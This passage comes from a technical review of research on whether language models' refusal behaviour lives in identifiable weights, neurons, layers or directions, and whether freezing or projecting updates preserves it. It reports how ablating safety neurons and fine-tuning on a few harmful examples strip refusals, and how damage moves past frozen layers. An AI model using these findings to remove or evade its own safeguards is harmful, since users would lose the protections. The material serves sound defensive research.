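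Removing the weights that also score highly on ordinary instructions lowered SNIP's overlap from 0.29 to 0.18 in one setting on Llama 2 7B Chat. In the example above, this would happen if the utility selection contained 36 of the 80 shared weights and none of the others, leaving 44 shared weights out of 244. For safety neurons in the same model, the overlap fell from 0.62 to 0.16. The weights and neurons on which the datasets agree most are therefore disproportionately those the model also needs for ordinary text, while those that seem to serve safety alone vary most between datasets.

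A further problem with NLSR is that many different pairs of adapter matrices have the same product. Two training runs could change the model in the same way and still produce adapter matrices with their largest entries in different positions. NLSR's low overlaps may therefore reflect how LoRA factors an update more than where the model's safety behaviour is located.

### Why the selections differ

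The choice of dataset clearly matters. Li and colleagues tested the safety neurons of Llama 3 8B Instruct by adding datasets one at a time. The overlap seemed to settle, and the last dataset lowered it by only 3.3%. But nine of the ten datasets came from the same collection and covered almost the same subjects. When the researchers reversed the order, so that the original paper's dataset came last, that dataset lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

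They also built separate datasets for different kinds of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs and human trafficking. When two kinds of harm had more similar requests, SNIP and Wanda tended to make more similar selections for them, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For safety neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda figures are based on ten pairs of categories, and the relationship was not statistically significant for SNIP on Llama 2 7B Chat. Still, these figures fit the idea that a model refuses different kinds of request with partly different weights.

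Measurement error could also have lowered the overlap, even if the model has a single, well-defined safety region. SNIP and Wanda used only 128 examples per dataset, and a small error in a score can move a weight across the cut-off. Repeating the test with much larger datasets would show how much of the disagreement remains.

The layer method did worse than the others in one respect, because the boundaries it found by scaling layers depended on which harmless questions were used to count refusals. Its similarity gap was consistent across datasets. Using three sets of these questions, Li and colleagues found peaks at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2 and at layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. The original study had put the last safety layer at 14 in Llama 2 and 12 in Llama 3.

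Li and colleagues leave open why the selections differ. Safety behaviour may be spread across the model and depend on the request, or the region may exist but have no sharp boundary. Other neurons may also take over when a selected part stops working. Li and colleagues describe their results as a diagnosis of the methods' consistency, not a refutation of the ablation and training results.

### Whether safety has its own directions

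A safety region could also consist of directions rather than individual weights. Some defences assume that the update from safety training points along directions specific to safety, so that later training can avoid or follow them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models of one to seven billion parameters.

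They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, the one trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A singular value decomposition of this alignment update gave its principal directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model further, once on maths problems and once on harmful answers. If $U_k$ holds the $k$ strongest output directions of the alignment update, the part of a later update $\Delta W$ that lies along them is

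$$U_kU_k^\top\Delta W$$

The researchers added only this part to the aligned model and measured how much of the new behaviour remained. If the directions were specific to safety, they should account for much of the behaviour learned from harmful training but little of what was learned from maths training.

One measurement was the share of the update's "energy", its total squared size, that the projection keeps:

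$$\frac{\|U_kU_k^\top\Delta W\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W\|_F^2}$$

For example, if the update to one output is (3, 4) and we keep only the direction (1, 0), the projection keeps 9/25 (36%) of the energy. In the experiments, the share of energy kept rose linearly with the number of directions for both maths and harmful updates. It rose just as fast for random directions, so neither kind of training was concentrated in the alignment directions.

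The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. The table shows what happened when the projection kept half the directions, as averages over the five models. A language model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Part of the later update added to the aligned model | School maths accuracy, after training on maths | Harmfulness, after training on harmful answers |
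|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 1.77 |
| Half, along random directions | 47.8% | 2.07 |
| Half, along randomly chosen alignment directions | 47.8% | 2.08 |
| Half, along the strongest alignment directions | 49.4% | 2.30 |
| All | 56.0% | 2.77 |

The strongest alignment directions carried more of both kinds of learning than random directions with the same energy. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore describe them as directions in which any change has a large effect, rather than as safety directions.

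The table still allows that the strongest directions matter slightly more for safety than for maths. They carried 49% of the improvement in maths, against 37% for random directions. For harmfulness the figures were 53% and about 31%, so the advantage was nearly twice as large. This is a hint at most, because the two scales are not directly comparable and the maths differences are small. The results are therefore stronger evidence against directions that serve safety alone than against directions that matter somewhat more for safety.

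In a more practical test, the researchers trained models on maths mixed with a smaller share of harmful answers, then removed the part of the update that lay along the strongest alignment directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random directions, but maths accuracy fell faster. Removing the alignment directions from one layer at a time also did not separate harmfulness from maths ability in any of the ten layers they tried in the smallest Qwen model.

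Further checks on two Qwen models make it unlikely that the results come simply from damage to the models. Across the projections, accuracy on MMLU stayed within about a percentage point, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless requests.

### What the alignment update contains

Safety is hard to isolate in the alignment update, because companies train their released models to do many things at once. In all five models, the update improved both safety and school maths. In the smallest Qwen model, maths accuracy rose from 21% to 47%. So it is unsurprising that the strongest directions of such an update help with further training on maths.

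Ponkshe and colleagues anticipated this objection and also trained base models on safe answers alone, which should produce updates closer to pure safety training. The experiments gave similar results. However, this training lowered the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B only from 4.27 to 3.54, while the released chat version scores 1.74, so the update is a poor source of safety directions. The researchers also repeated the weight experiments on a small Llama model trained with DPO on safety preferences and found the same pattern.

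### Overlap between updates

Safety directions might exist somewhere outside the strongest alignment directions. Ponkshe and colleagues therefore compared whole updates with one another. For each update, they took as many of its strongest output directions as they needed to cover a chosen share of its energy. If the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are these directions for two updates, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions respectively, the overlap between the two subspaces is

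$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)}$$

The overlap is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one lies inside the other. For two single directions, it is the square of their cosine similarity, so (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) overlap by 0.36. Random subspaces overlap on average by the larger of $k_1$ and $k_2$, divided by the number of dimensions in the full space. For subspaces of 100 and 200 dimensions in a 2,000-dimensional space, that is 0.1.

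If safety has its own subspace, the updates from safety training and harmful training should overlap most, because they change the same behaviour in opposite directions. In every model, all the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance would predict, but the maths and harmful updates overlapped more than the alignment and harmful updates. When the researchers used the updates from training on safe answers alone, the safety and maths updates overlapped most.

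Part of this may be due to how the updates were produced. The maths and harmful updates both came from short training runs that used the same settings and started from the same model, whereas the alignment updates came from the companies' own, much more extensive training.

The measure also compares only the directions in which updates write their output, not the inputs that trigger them. Two updates that write to the same output direction get an overlap of 1 even if their input directions are at right angles, in which case an input along one direction would not trigger the other update. Jain, Lubana and colleagues found that unsafe requests triggered safety updates much more strongly than safe requests did, so these updates may be specific to safety because of their input directions, which these tests leave out.

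### Overlapping activations can still be separable

Ponkshe and colleagues also applied the overlap measure to activations. They gave three versions of each model 5,000 maths problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts, then compared the principal directions of the activations. If harmful content had its own subspace, the two harmful sets should overlap more with each other than with maths. Sometimes they did, but sometimes a harmful set overlapped more with maths. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the results were similar at every layer, and they remained similar when the researchers replaced the maths problems with other harmless prompts.

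At first sight, this conflicts with the evidence for refusal directions and with the linear probes that distinguish harmful from harmless instructions very accurately. A small example shows why it doesn't. Suppose activations have two numbers:

| Type of prompt | Activations |
|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) and (1, −1) |
| Harmful | (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) |

Each type spans the whole plane, so their subspaces overlap completely, but the sign of the first number still separates them perfectly. A probe can therefore tell two types of activations apart even when their subspaces are the same, as long as a line separates them.

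Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that strongly control refusal in a given model and layer. They dispute the stronger assumption that such directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and keeps doing so after the weights change. Their finding is therefore narrower than the claim that harmful and harmless content cannot be separated linearly.

### Structure that a test of top directions would miss

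The strongest directions of an update are not necessarily the ones that matter most for safety. Suppose an update has 100 directions of strength 10 that improve instruction-following and 5 of strength 1 that produce refusals. The refusal directions hold only 0.05% of the update's energy (the sum of squared strengths), and none of them are among the 100 strongest, but removing them could still end refusals.

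*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) makes a similar theoretical argument. It counts a feature as safety-relevant if it is systematically more or less active in refusals than in harmful answers, and defines the safety subspace as all linear combinations of these features' directions. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a sparse autoencoder can recover this subspace with arbitrarily small error, while any method that identifies it directly from the original activations has an error that cannot be reduced to zero.

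The proof assumes that a small set of safety-relevant features exists, so it cannot be evidence for such a set. It does show that failing to find the set among a model's ordinary directions would be weak evidence against its existence. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) takes a middle position. It describes safety and general learning as overlapping heavily in the original weights, and rewrites the weights in a form meant to separate them better.

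### Safety neurons across languages

Neurons that matter for safety in many languages would be better evidence for a common mechanism than neurons selected using one English dataset. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for such neurons in the attention blocks of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using English and six other languages. For each language, they selected the neurons that mattered most for jailbreaks and excluded those that also mattered for ordinary requests.

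The second step removed most of the selected neurons. Between 91% and 95% of the neurons important for ordinary requests were also important for jailbreaks, and less than 0.3% of neurons remained. Ablating the remaining neurons raised the average attack success rate by 26 to 37 points, depending on the model and benchmark, while ablating the same number of random neurons changed it by less than 3 points.

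Ablating the neurons that a language shared with English had a smaller effect. It raised attack success in the other languages by 6 to 12 points, while ablating random neurons again made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these languages rely heavily on an English-based core for refusal. The results support a shared component, but it accounts for only part of the effect. The neurons in it also varied from language to language, so no single set served all the languages.

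Training gave stronger evidence that the selection matters. The researchers trained only the English safety neurons, about half a per cent of the parameters, on safety examples in several languages:

| Attack success on multilingual jailbreaks | Before training | Random neurons trained | English safety neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.9% | 19.5% | 8.8% |
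| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5% | 13.1% | 2.2% |

The benefit also extended to Bengali when the training data left it out. In the Llama model, attack success in Bengali fell from 66% to 13% on one benchmark and from 73% to 15% on another. Training random neurons instead, again without Bengali, would show whether this drop depends on the selected neurons or only on training in several other languages.

### Safety neurons across text and images

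Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, extended the search to models that accept images. They used requests in ten languages and selected neurons in the MLP blocks. Some requests had the harmful content mainly in the text, and others had it mainly in the image.

Within one language, the neurons for the two kinds of request overlapped by 70% to 80%. Between related languages such as French, Spanish and German, the overlap was 55% to 60%, and between Chinese and the European languages it was 30% to 40%. Random selections of this size would overlap by a few per cent at most. Zhao and colleagues had found overlaps below 30% between most languages, but they used a different score and included attention neurons.

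Ablation in Qwen3-VL-8B satisfied Li and colleagues' first two criteria well:

| | Before ablation | Random neurons ablated | Safety neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, harm mainly in the image | 30.7% | 26.1% | 51.2% |
| Attack success, harm mainly in the text | 19.6% | 20.7% | 58.4% |
| Multilingual maths | 67.7 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Tasks combining images and text | 66.6 | 65.3 | 66.1 |

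The selected neurons matter far more for refusal than random ones do, and the model performs general tasks just as well without them. The choice of neurons mattered much less in training. Training the safety neurons lowered attack success to 6.2% for image-based requests and 5.5% for text-based ones, while training random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 7.7% and 7.3%. A model may therefore rely on particular neurons to refuse and still be able to learn to refuse with others.

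If random neurons are nearly as good a target for training, Shi and colleagues' evidence for shared safety representations is also weaker. They found that training the safety neurons identified with one kind of request lowered attack success on the other kind by 45% to 60% on average, but this transfer need not depend on the neurons being shared.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, describes other methods that made models safer in less common languages by editing a sparse set of weights, transplanting a few layers or adjusting particular attention heads. If all of these work, safety behaviour can be changed from many places in a model, and success in one place is little evidence that it is the only one.

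### How the ablation results fit

Ablation can identify weights that a model needs to refuse, but several different sets of weights can each be necessary. Suppose refusing involves five successive steps, from recognising the subject of a request to writing the first words of an apology, and each step relies on its own few weights. Ablating the weights for any one step would end refusals. Two methods that found the weights for different steps would both pass the ablation test, even if they had selected no weights in common.

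The studies also looked for different things. The most successful ablation studies excluded whatever general tasks need and tested what was left. Ponkshe and colleagues started from the strongest directions of an update, where general learning is most likely to dominate. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* instead derived a few directions from the model's outputs, with the utility directions subtracted, and removing them ended most refusals. Such directions can exist in a finished model even if the principal directions of its alignment update are not specific to safety.

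Fine-tuning can disrupt safety by changing weights outside an identified safety region, even when ablating that region has little effect on benchmarks. Ablation leaves the rest of the model unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once, including those that safety shares with other abilities.

Together, the results suggest that small sets of parts matter much more for refusal than for most other tasks, but belong to a larger mechanism that safety shares with general abilities. They give little support to the idea of a single region with a clear boundary. Li and colleagues' ten selections could be used for a more direct test than counting shared weights. Researchers could ablate the weights selected with one dataset and measure refusals on the others, then ablate only the weights common to all ten. If ablating only the common weights ended refusals of every kind, the differences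 between selections would be mostly noise around a stable core. If ablating each selection mainly affected requests like those used to find it, the model would have several partly separate mechanisms for refusing.

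## Whether freezing safety-critical parameters preserves safety

If a model's refusals depend on a few per cent of its weights, an obvious defence is to freeze those weights whenever the model is trained on something new. The experiments on Expected Safety Impact froze 90% of the weights and trained only those that safety hardly depends on. Freezing only the safety-critical weights would leave far more of the model trainable, but this works only when the later training does little to push the model away from refusing.

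### The first test

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat in 2024. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a few examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and froze the weights with the highest safety scores. The table shows attack success rates afterwards:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
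|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 10% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 10 fine-tuning examples, freezing about half the weights cut the attack success rate from 53% to 34%. With 100 examples, freezing them made no difference. Freezing a random half might also have produced some of the improvement at 10 examples, since it would also have left the model with fewer weights to train.

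The researchers suggest that fine-tuning created new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. This would resemble what Lee, Bai and colleagues found in GPT-2, where DPO bypassed the neurons that promote toxic words without removing them.

### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, are more optimistic. They observe that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge. They propose that safety training teaches it only to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They call this superficial because current models choose at the start of the answer and do not keep reconsidering. In NC State's *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, Li gives the example of a model that refuses to explain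 how to steal money but is more likely to help if the user wants to steal it for a good cause.

To test the hypothesis, Li and Kim took harmful requests, added the opening of either a refusal or a helpful answer, and compared the resulting activations with those for the request alone. The activations for the request alone were closer to those with the refusal opening in safety-trained models, and closer to those with the helpful opening in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim accept that this result is necessary for their hypothesis but does not prove it.

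If safety is a simple two-way choice, a small part of the model might be enough to make it. Li and Kim scored whole neurons for safety and utility, removed groups of them, and sorted them into four kinds by the effect. Complex units, which serve both purposes, are whatever remains after the other three:

| Kind of unit | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
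| Safety-critical | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Utility-critical | 13.3% | 6.8% | 1.3% |
| Redundant | 14.8% | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Complex | 70.6% | 85.2% | 83.3% |

Removing the safety-critical units from Llama 2 raised the average attack success rate from 10% to 66% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tests by only 1.3 points. But even on this account, most units are complex, meaning that they support both safety and general ability.

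Li and Kim then fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and sorted its units again. More than 65% of the safety-critical units had changed category, mostly to the complex category. They conclude that fine-tuning repurposes units that used to serve safety. Some of these changes may mean little, because a tiny shift in score can move a unit near a cut-off into another category.

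### Freezing the safety units

To prevent the takeover, Li and Kim froze all the safety-critical units and the complex units that mattered most for safety, a little over 7% of Llama 2. In a second setting they froze all the complex units too. They fine-tuned on Alpaca, Dolly or the GSM8K maths problems, all ordinary data. These are the shares of answers to HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, that a separate safety model judged unsafe:

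| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning | Nothing frozen | Safety-critical and top complex units frozen | Safety-critical and all complex units frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 2.4% | 18.4% | 12.1% | 7.9% |
| Llama 2, Dolly | 2.4% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 2.4% | 17.9% | 11.5% | 9.7% |
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 5.8% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 5.8% | 60.0% | 51.8% | 42.1% |
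| Mistral, Alpaca | 45.5% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 45.5% | 93.9% | 89.4% | 80.3% |

Freezing helped every time, but it never kept the model as safe as before. In Llama 2, the smaller freeze prevented about 40% of the increase in unsafe answers. In the other two models, where fine-tuning did more damage, it prevented between 9% and 29%. (Computational limits also led Li and Kim to freeze the first 12 layers of Llama 3, so its results are harder to interpret.)

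Freezing had only a small effect on adaptability in these experiments, although *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes limited adaptability as an inherent drawback of freezing. After training on Alpaca, Llama 2 averaged 60.7% on ten general tests both with and without freezing. The frozen models reached the same training loss or a lower one, but they needed twice as many passes through the data.

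It is less clear how much the choice of units matters. Li and Kim point out that LoRA, which freezes all the original weights, weakened safety more than full fine-tuning. That is a poor control, because a LoRA adapter can change the output of every matrix it is attached to. Their comparison with other ways of choosing what to freeze is more useful. When 28% of Llama 2 was frozen during training on Alpaca, 8.2% of answers were unsafe with their selection and 12.1% with the "safety layers" of Li, Yao and colleagues. When 6% or 7% was frozen, 12.1% were unsafe with their selection and 12.4% with Zhao and colleagues' neuron score. So at the smaller size, two quite different scores protected the model about equally well on this benchmark. Comparing them with a random selection of the same size would show how much either score contributes.

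### Freezing combinations of weights

Freezing individual weights may not preserve refusals, because refusals can depend on a combination of weights. Suppose that activations during refusals mostly lie along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and that an output has the weights (1, 1). Its response along that direction is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Changing both weights, to (1.8, 0.4), leaves the response at 1.4. But if only the first weight is frozen, changing the second still changes the response.

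*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* therefore rewrites each weight matrix before freezing anything. It collects the activations that harmful requests and their refusals produce, finds their principal directions, and puts these in the columns of a matrix $U$. The new coordinates are

$$\tilde W = WU$$

Each entry of $\tilde W$ is the response of one output to one principal direction. The method freezes the entries that refusals are most sensitive to and trains the rest.

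In a Llama 2 7B model with extra safety training, fine-tuning on an ordinary task raised the average attack success rate, which includes attacks using three kinds of jailbreak, to 53.8%. Freezing 10% of the ordinary weights lowered the rate to 34.0%, and freezing 50% lowered it to 18.4%. Freezing 10% of the entries in the new coordinates instead lowered it to 14.7%.

The advantage was smaller in the official chat version of Llama 2. Attack success after training on GSM8K was 20.8% with nothing frozen, 9.2% with the most important ordinary weights frozen, and 6.9% with entries frozen in the new coordinates. Maths accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Freezing 1% of the new entries protected the model as well as freezing 10%. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show whether the protection comes from freezing or from how the change of coordinates alters training.

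The same paper tested Zhao and colleagues' safety neurons. In all six models, attack success was higher with these neurons frozen than with nothing frozen. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 54.4% with them frozen and 9.3% without freezing. Freezing alone is unlikely to cause so much damage. The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each method, so the models with frozen neurons may have moved further from their starting point.

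### Fixed weights, changing inputs

A frozen neuron can stop detecting harmful requests even though its weights never change, because training can change its inputs. Suppose a neuron signals harm by activating when the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1. A harmful request initially produces inputs of 0.8 and 0.6, so the neuron activates. If training changes an earlier layer so that the same request produces 0.5 and 0.3, the neuron no longer activates.

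In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) studied this problem for general abilities. In a small image-recognition network, Aguilar could cut the connections from trainable neurons into frozen ones. With those connections cut and a carefully chosen 70% of the neurons frozen, the network kept 57% accuracy on its old task while learning a new one. When the connections were left in place, freezing the same neurons preserved less accuracy than freezing a random selection.

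Transformers are hard to divide into independent parts, because every layer reads a running sum to which all the earlier layers have added. Aguilar taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B under deliberately harsh training and recorded the lowest of its scores on three general tests, where guessing gives about 25%. The score fell from 58% to 26% with nothing frozen. It was 43% with the attention blocks and a random third of the MLP weights frozen, and 50% when Aguilar instead chose to freeze the MLP weights whose changes would disturb the outputs most. The choice of weights therefore mattered, but even the better choice did not fully preserve the score.

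One way to keep a transformer layer's inputs fixed is to freeze every earlier layer too. The most thorough test of freezing as a safety defence takes this approach.

### Where refusal can be restored

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each of six safety-trained models on up to 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The models came from four families and had 7 to 14 billion parameters. They refused more than 90% of harmful test requests before this training and almost none afterwards.

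The damaged models still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on each original model's activations and applied it unchanged to the damaged model. They measured the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. This probability was between 0.75 and 0.995 across the six models and four depths, usually better than a classifier based only on which words the prompts contained. But the scores had shifted as a whole, so classifying prompts with the probe's original cut-off was often little more accurate than guessing.

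Most of the ability to tell the prompts apart comes from pre-training, so its survival after the attack is weak evidence that any of the safety training remains. Probes trained on three base models that had never had safety training scored between 0.91 and 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for probes on their safety-trained counterparts.

To find where refusal could be restored, Lee and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the original and damaged models on the same text. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's entire activation with the original's, first for the request and then for every token of the answer. The damaged model's later layers then processed the replaced activations as usual. If the model refused, those layers could still produce a refusal when given the original model's activations.

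In Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, refusal returned abruptly between layers 12 and 15. Patching layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. Copying activations from a harmless prompt restored almost none. The transition depth is the shallowest tested layer at which refusal reaches half of its maximum. It was around the middle of the network in four models, about two-thirds of the way through Qwen2.5-14B, and four-fifths of the way through Yi-1.5-9B.

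### Freezing every layer up to that depth

The transition depth suggests a defence, which is to freeze every layer up to and including it. The frozen layers then compute exactly what they did before, so training cannot change their inputs. Lee and colleagues repeated the attack with these layers frozen and 100 harmful examples. The ranges cover three runs:

| Model | Layers frozen | Refused before | Refused after, with freezing | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, with freezing |
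|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Refusal collapsed in every model. Full fine-tuning of Llama with the same layers frozen also left refusal at 0% to 1%, so the collapse was not a side effect of using adapters.

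Lee and colleagues also tested the published "safety layers". According to *Surgery* (2026), the original defence by Li, Yao and colleagues blocks gradients in those layers so that later training cannot change them. Li, Yao and colleagues had evaluated it with ordinary instructions and with data containing a hidden trigger. When Lee and colleagues used harmful examples instead, the four models with published safety layers refused at most 19% of requests, compared with over 90% originally. Freezing an equally wide band of other layers worked about as well.

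The last two columns of the table show a separate safety model's judgements of the answers. By this measure, freezing made unsafe answers less common in all six models, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect. The share of answers that were safe but contained no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Nearly all of these answers were fluent, and two-thirds included a legal or ethical warning. Some only restated the request and called it illegal, so they counted as failures to refuse even though they contained nothing an attacker could use.

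### A few harmful examples

Freezing worked much better when the training data contained fewer harmful examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that four of the models refused:

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
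| Tülu 3 8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |

Freezing the layers that patching located preserved nearly all refusals in Llama and OLMo 2 7B. Freezing other layers protected these models far less, so patching had found layers that matter for refusal. In Yi, freezing other layers worked nearly as well. The attack on OLMo 2 13B failed at the lowest doses even with nothing frozen.

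A company that offers fine-tuning is more likely to receive ordinary data with some harmful examples mixed in. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 examples. When 5 were harmful, the model refused at most 10% of requests with nothing frozen, and 74% to 92% with the layers identified as safety-critical frozen. The partly frozen model still learned its ordinary task, though slightly less well. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8% to 14% of requests. Freezing can protect against a few harmful examples included by accident, but not against a customer who chooses how many to include.

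### How the damage moves

When 18 layers of Llama were frozen, training had to remove refusal some other way. To see how, the researchers repeated the patching experiment on models attacked with different numbers of layers frozen:

| Layers frozen | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
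| 0–27 | 30 or later in all three |

The transition must lie above the frozen layers, because those layers are identical in the two models and patching them changes nothing. It could have appeared in the next free layer, but in Llama it moved about ten layers further up. In the other five models it also lay above the boundary, usually by two to four layers.

The ordinary attack also changed Llama's upper layers. But the attacked model still refused when its layer 15 activations were replaced with the original model's, so the upper-layer changes alone were not enough to remove refusal. With the lower layers frozen, the average change to each unfrozen matrix was 57% larger than in the ordinary attack, and the upper-layer changes were now sufficient. Patching in the opposite direction confirmed this. Copying late-layer activations from the model attacked under freezing into the original model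 eliminated its refusals, whereas copying them from a harmlessly fine-tuned model left most refusals intact.

Freezing almost the whole network did not reliably preserve refusals. With only one or two layers free at the end, four models still lost nearly all their refusals. The two OLMo models kept between 33% and 96% of theirs, but a model with so few trainable layers has much less capacity to learn anything else.

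### Why finding a mechanism does not protect it

One successful intervention is enough to show that a part of the model matters for refusal. Freezing that part is a successful defence only if training cannot remove refusal by changing anything else, which is a much higher standard. Patching identified where one particular attack had damaged refusal, but it could not show what training would do if those parameters were frozen.

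Gradient descent reduces the loss by adjusting whichever weights are not frozen. It can therefore change how later layers respond to harm even when the frozen layers still detect it.

Lee and colleagues compare this with a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the layer where a similar tracing method locates a fact in a language model is not the layer where editing the fact works best.

### Why the freezing studies disagree

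The studies used different data and froze different parts. Converting their results to the share of harmful requests refused makes them easier to compare. The last two rows are for Llama 3.1 8B and the others are for Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Study | Training data | Frozen part | Refused, nothing frozen | Refused, with freezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* | 10 ordinary examples | 48% of weights | 47% | 66% |
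| | 100 ordinary examples | 48% of weights | 6% | 6% |
| Li and Kim | All 52,000 Alpaca examples | About 7% of units | 95% | 97% |
| *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* | School maths | Weights most important for safety | 79% | 91% |
| Lee and colleagues | 5 harmful examples | 18 of 32 layers | 0–5% | 91–96% |
| | 100 harmful examples | 18 of 32 layers | 0% | 0–1% |

Li and Kim attribute their better results to choosing whole neurons and searching the entire model at once, and they stress that their freeze preserved safety even when the model was trained on all of Alpaca. But the comparison is misleading, because 100 Alpaca examples eliminated nearly all refusals in the earlier test, while Li and Kim's model kept 95% of its refusals after training on the full dataset with nothing frozen. The two studies must have trained the model very differently, and Li and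 Kim's freeze had much less damage to prevent.

The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how strongly training weakens refusal, and harmless data can weaken it as much as harmful data. The results fit a simpler explanation, that freezing increases the amount of training needed to remove refusal but does not make removal impossible. Five harmful examples were enough to break Llama's refusal without freezing, but not with it. With 100 examples, training broke refusal by changing the parameters that were not frozen. No study has yet tested this explanation directly by measuring the effect of freezing across the whole range of training amounts, using the same model and training settings with both harmful and harmless data.

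### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for defences based on where a behaviour is located in a model. Some of their examples come from their attempts to repair models that had already lost their refusal behaviour.

1. Test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works. Both freezing and a repair that removes the update's strongest directions failed this test, with refusal falling to zero.
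2. Report the range over which it works. Freezing protected Llama against 5 harmful examples but not 100, and either result alone would have been misleading.
3. Measure refusals of harmless requests. One repair restored refusal of 98% of harmful requests, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.
4. Compare it with a simpler change of the same size. Against two attacks designed to defeat repairs, shrinking the whole update restored as many refusals as a more elaborate method that kept only certain directions.
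5. Give the defender a way to see when it has failed. A detector based on the shape of the update caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs.

Li and Kim used only ordinary data in their experiments, so the first two checks remain open. The fifth is especially hard for freezing because a company would need to know whether a customer's data contains more harmful examples than the frozen model can withstand, and that limit varied between models.

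## Whether restricting the direction of updates preserves safety

Freezing limits which weights training can change. Other defences let all the adapted weights change but restrict the direction of the update, assuming that some directions are safe and others are not. Ponkshe and colleagues found evidence against the existence of directions that serve only safety, which makes this assumption doubtful, but papers on several such methods report large gains.

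### Projecting updates onto the alignment directions

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from the fact that many developers release both a base model and an aligned version of it. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base weights from the aligned weights to get an alignment matrix, $V$. They then fine-tune the aligned model with LoRA as usual and calculate how much of each matrix's update lies along the output directions of $V$. The projection is

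$$C\,\Delta W,\qquad C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

The method replaces the update $\Delta W$ with its projection $C\,\Delta W$ if the cosine similarity between the two falls below a threshold. Otherwise, it leaves the update unchanged.

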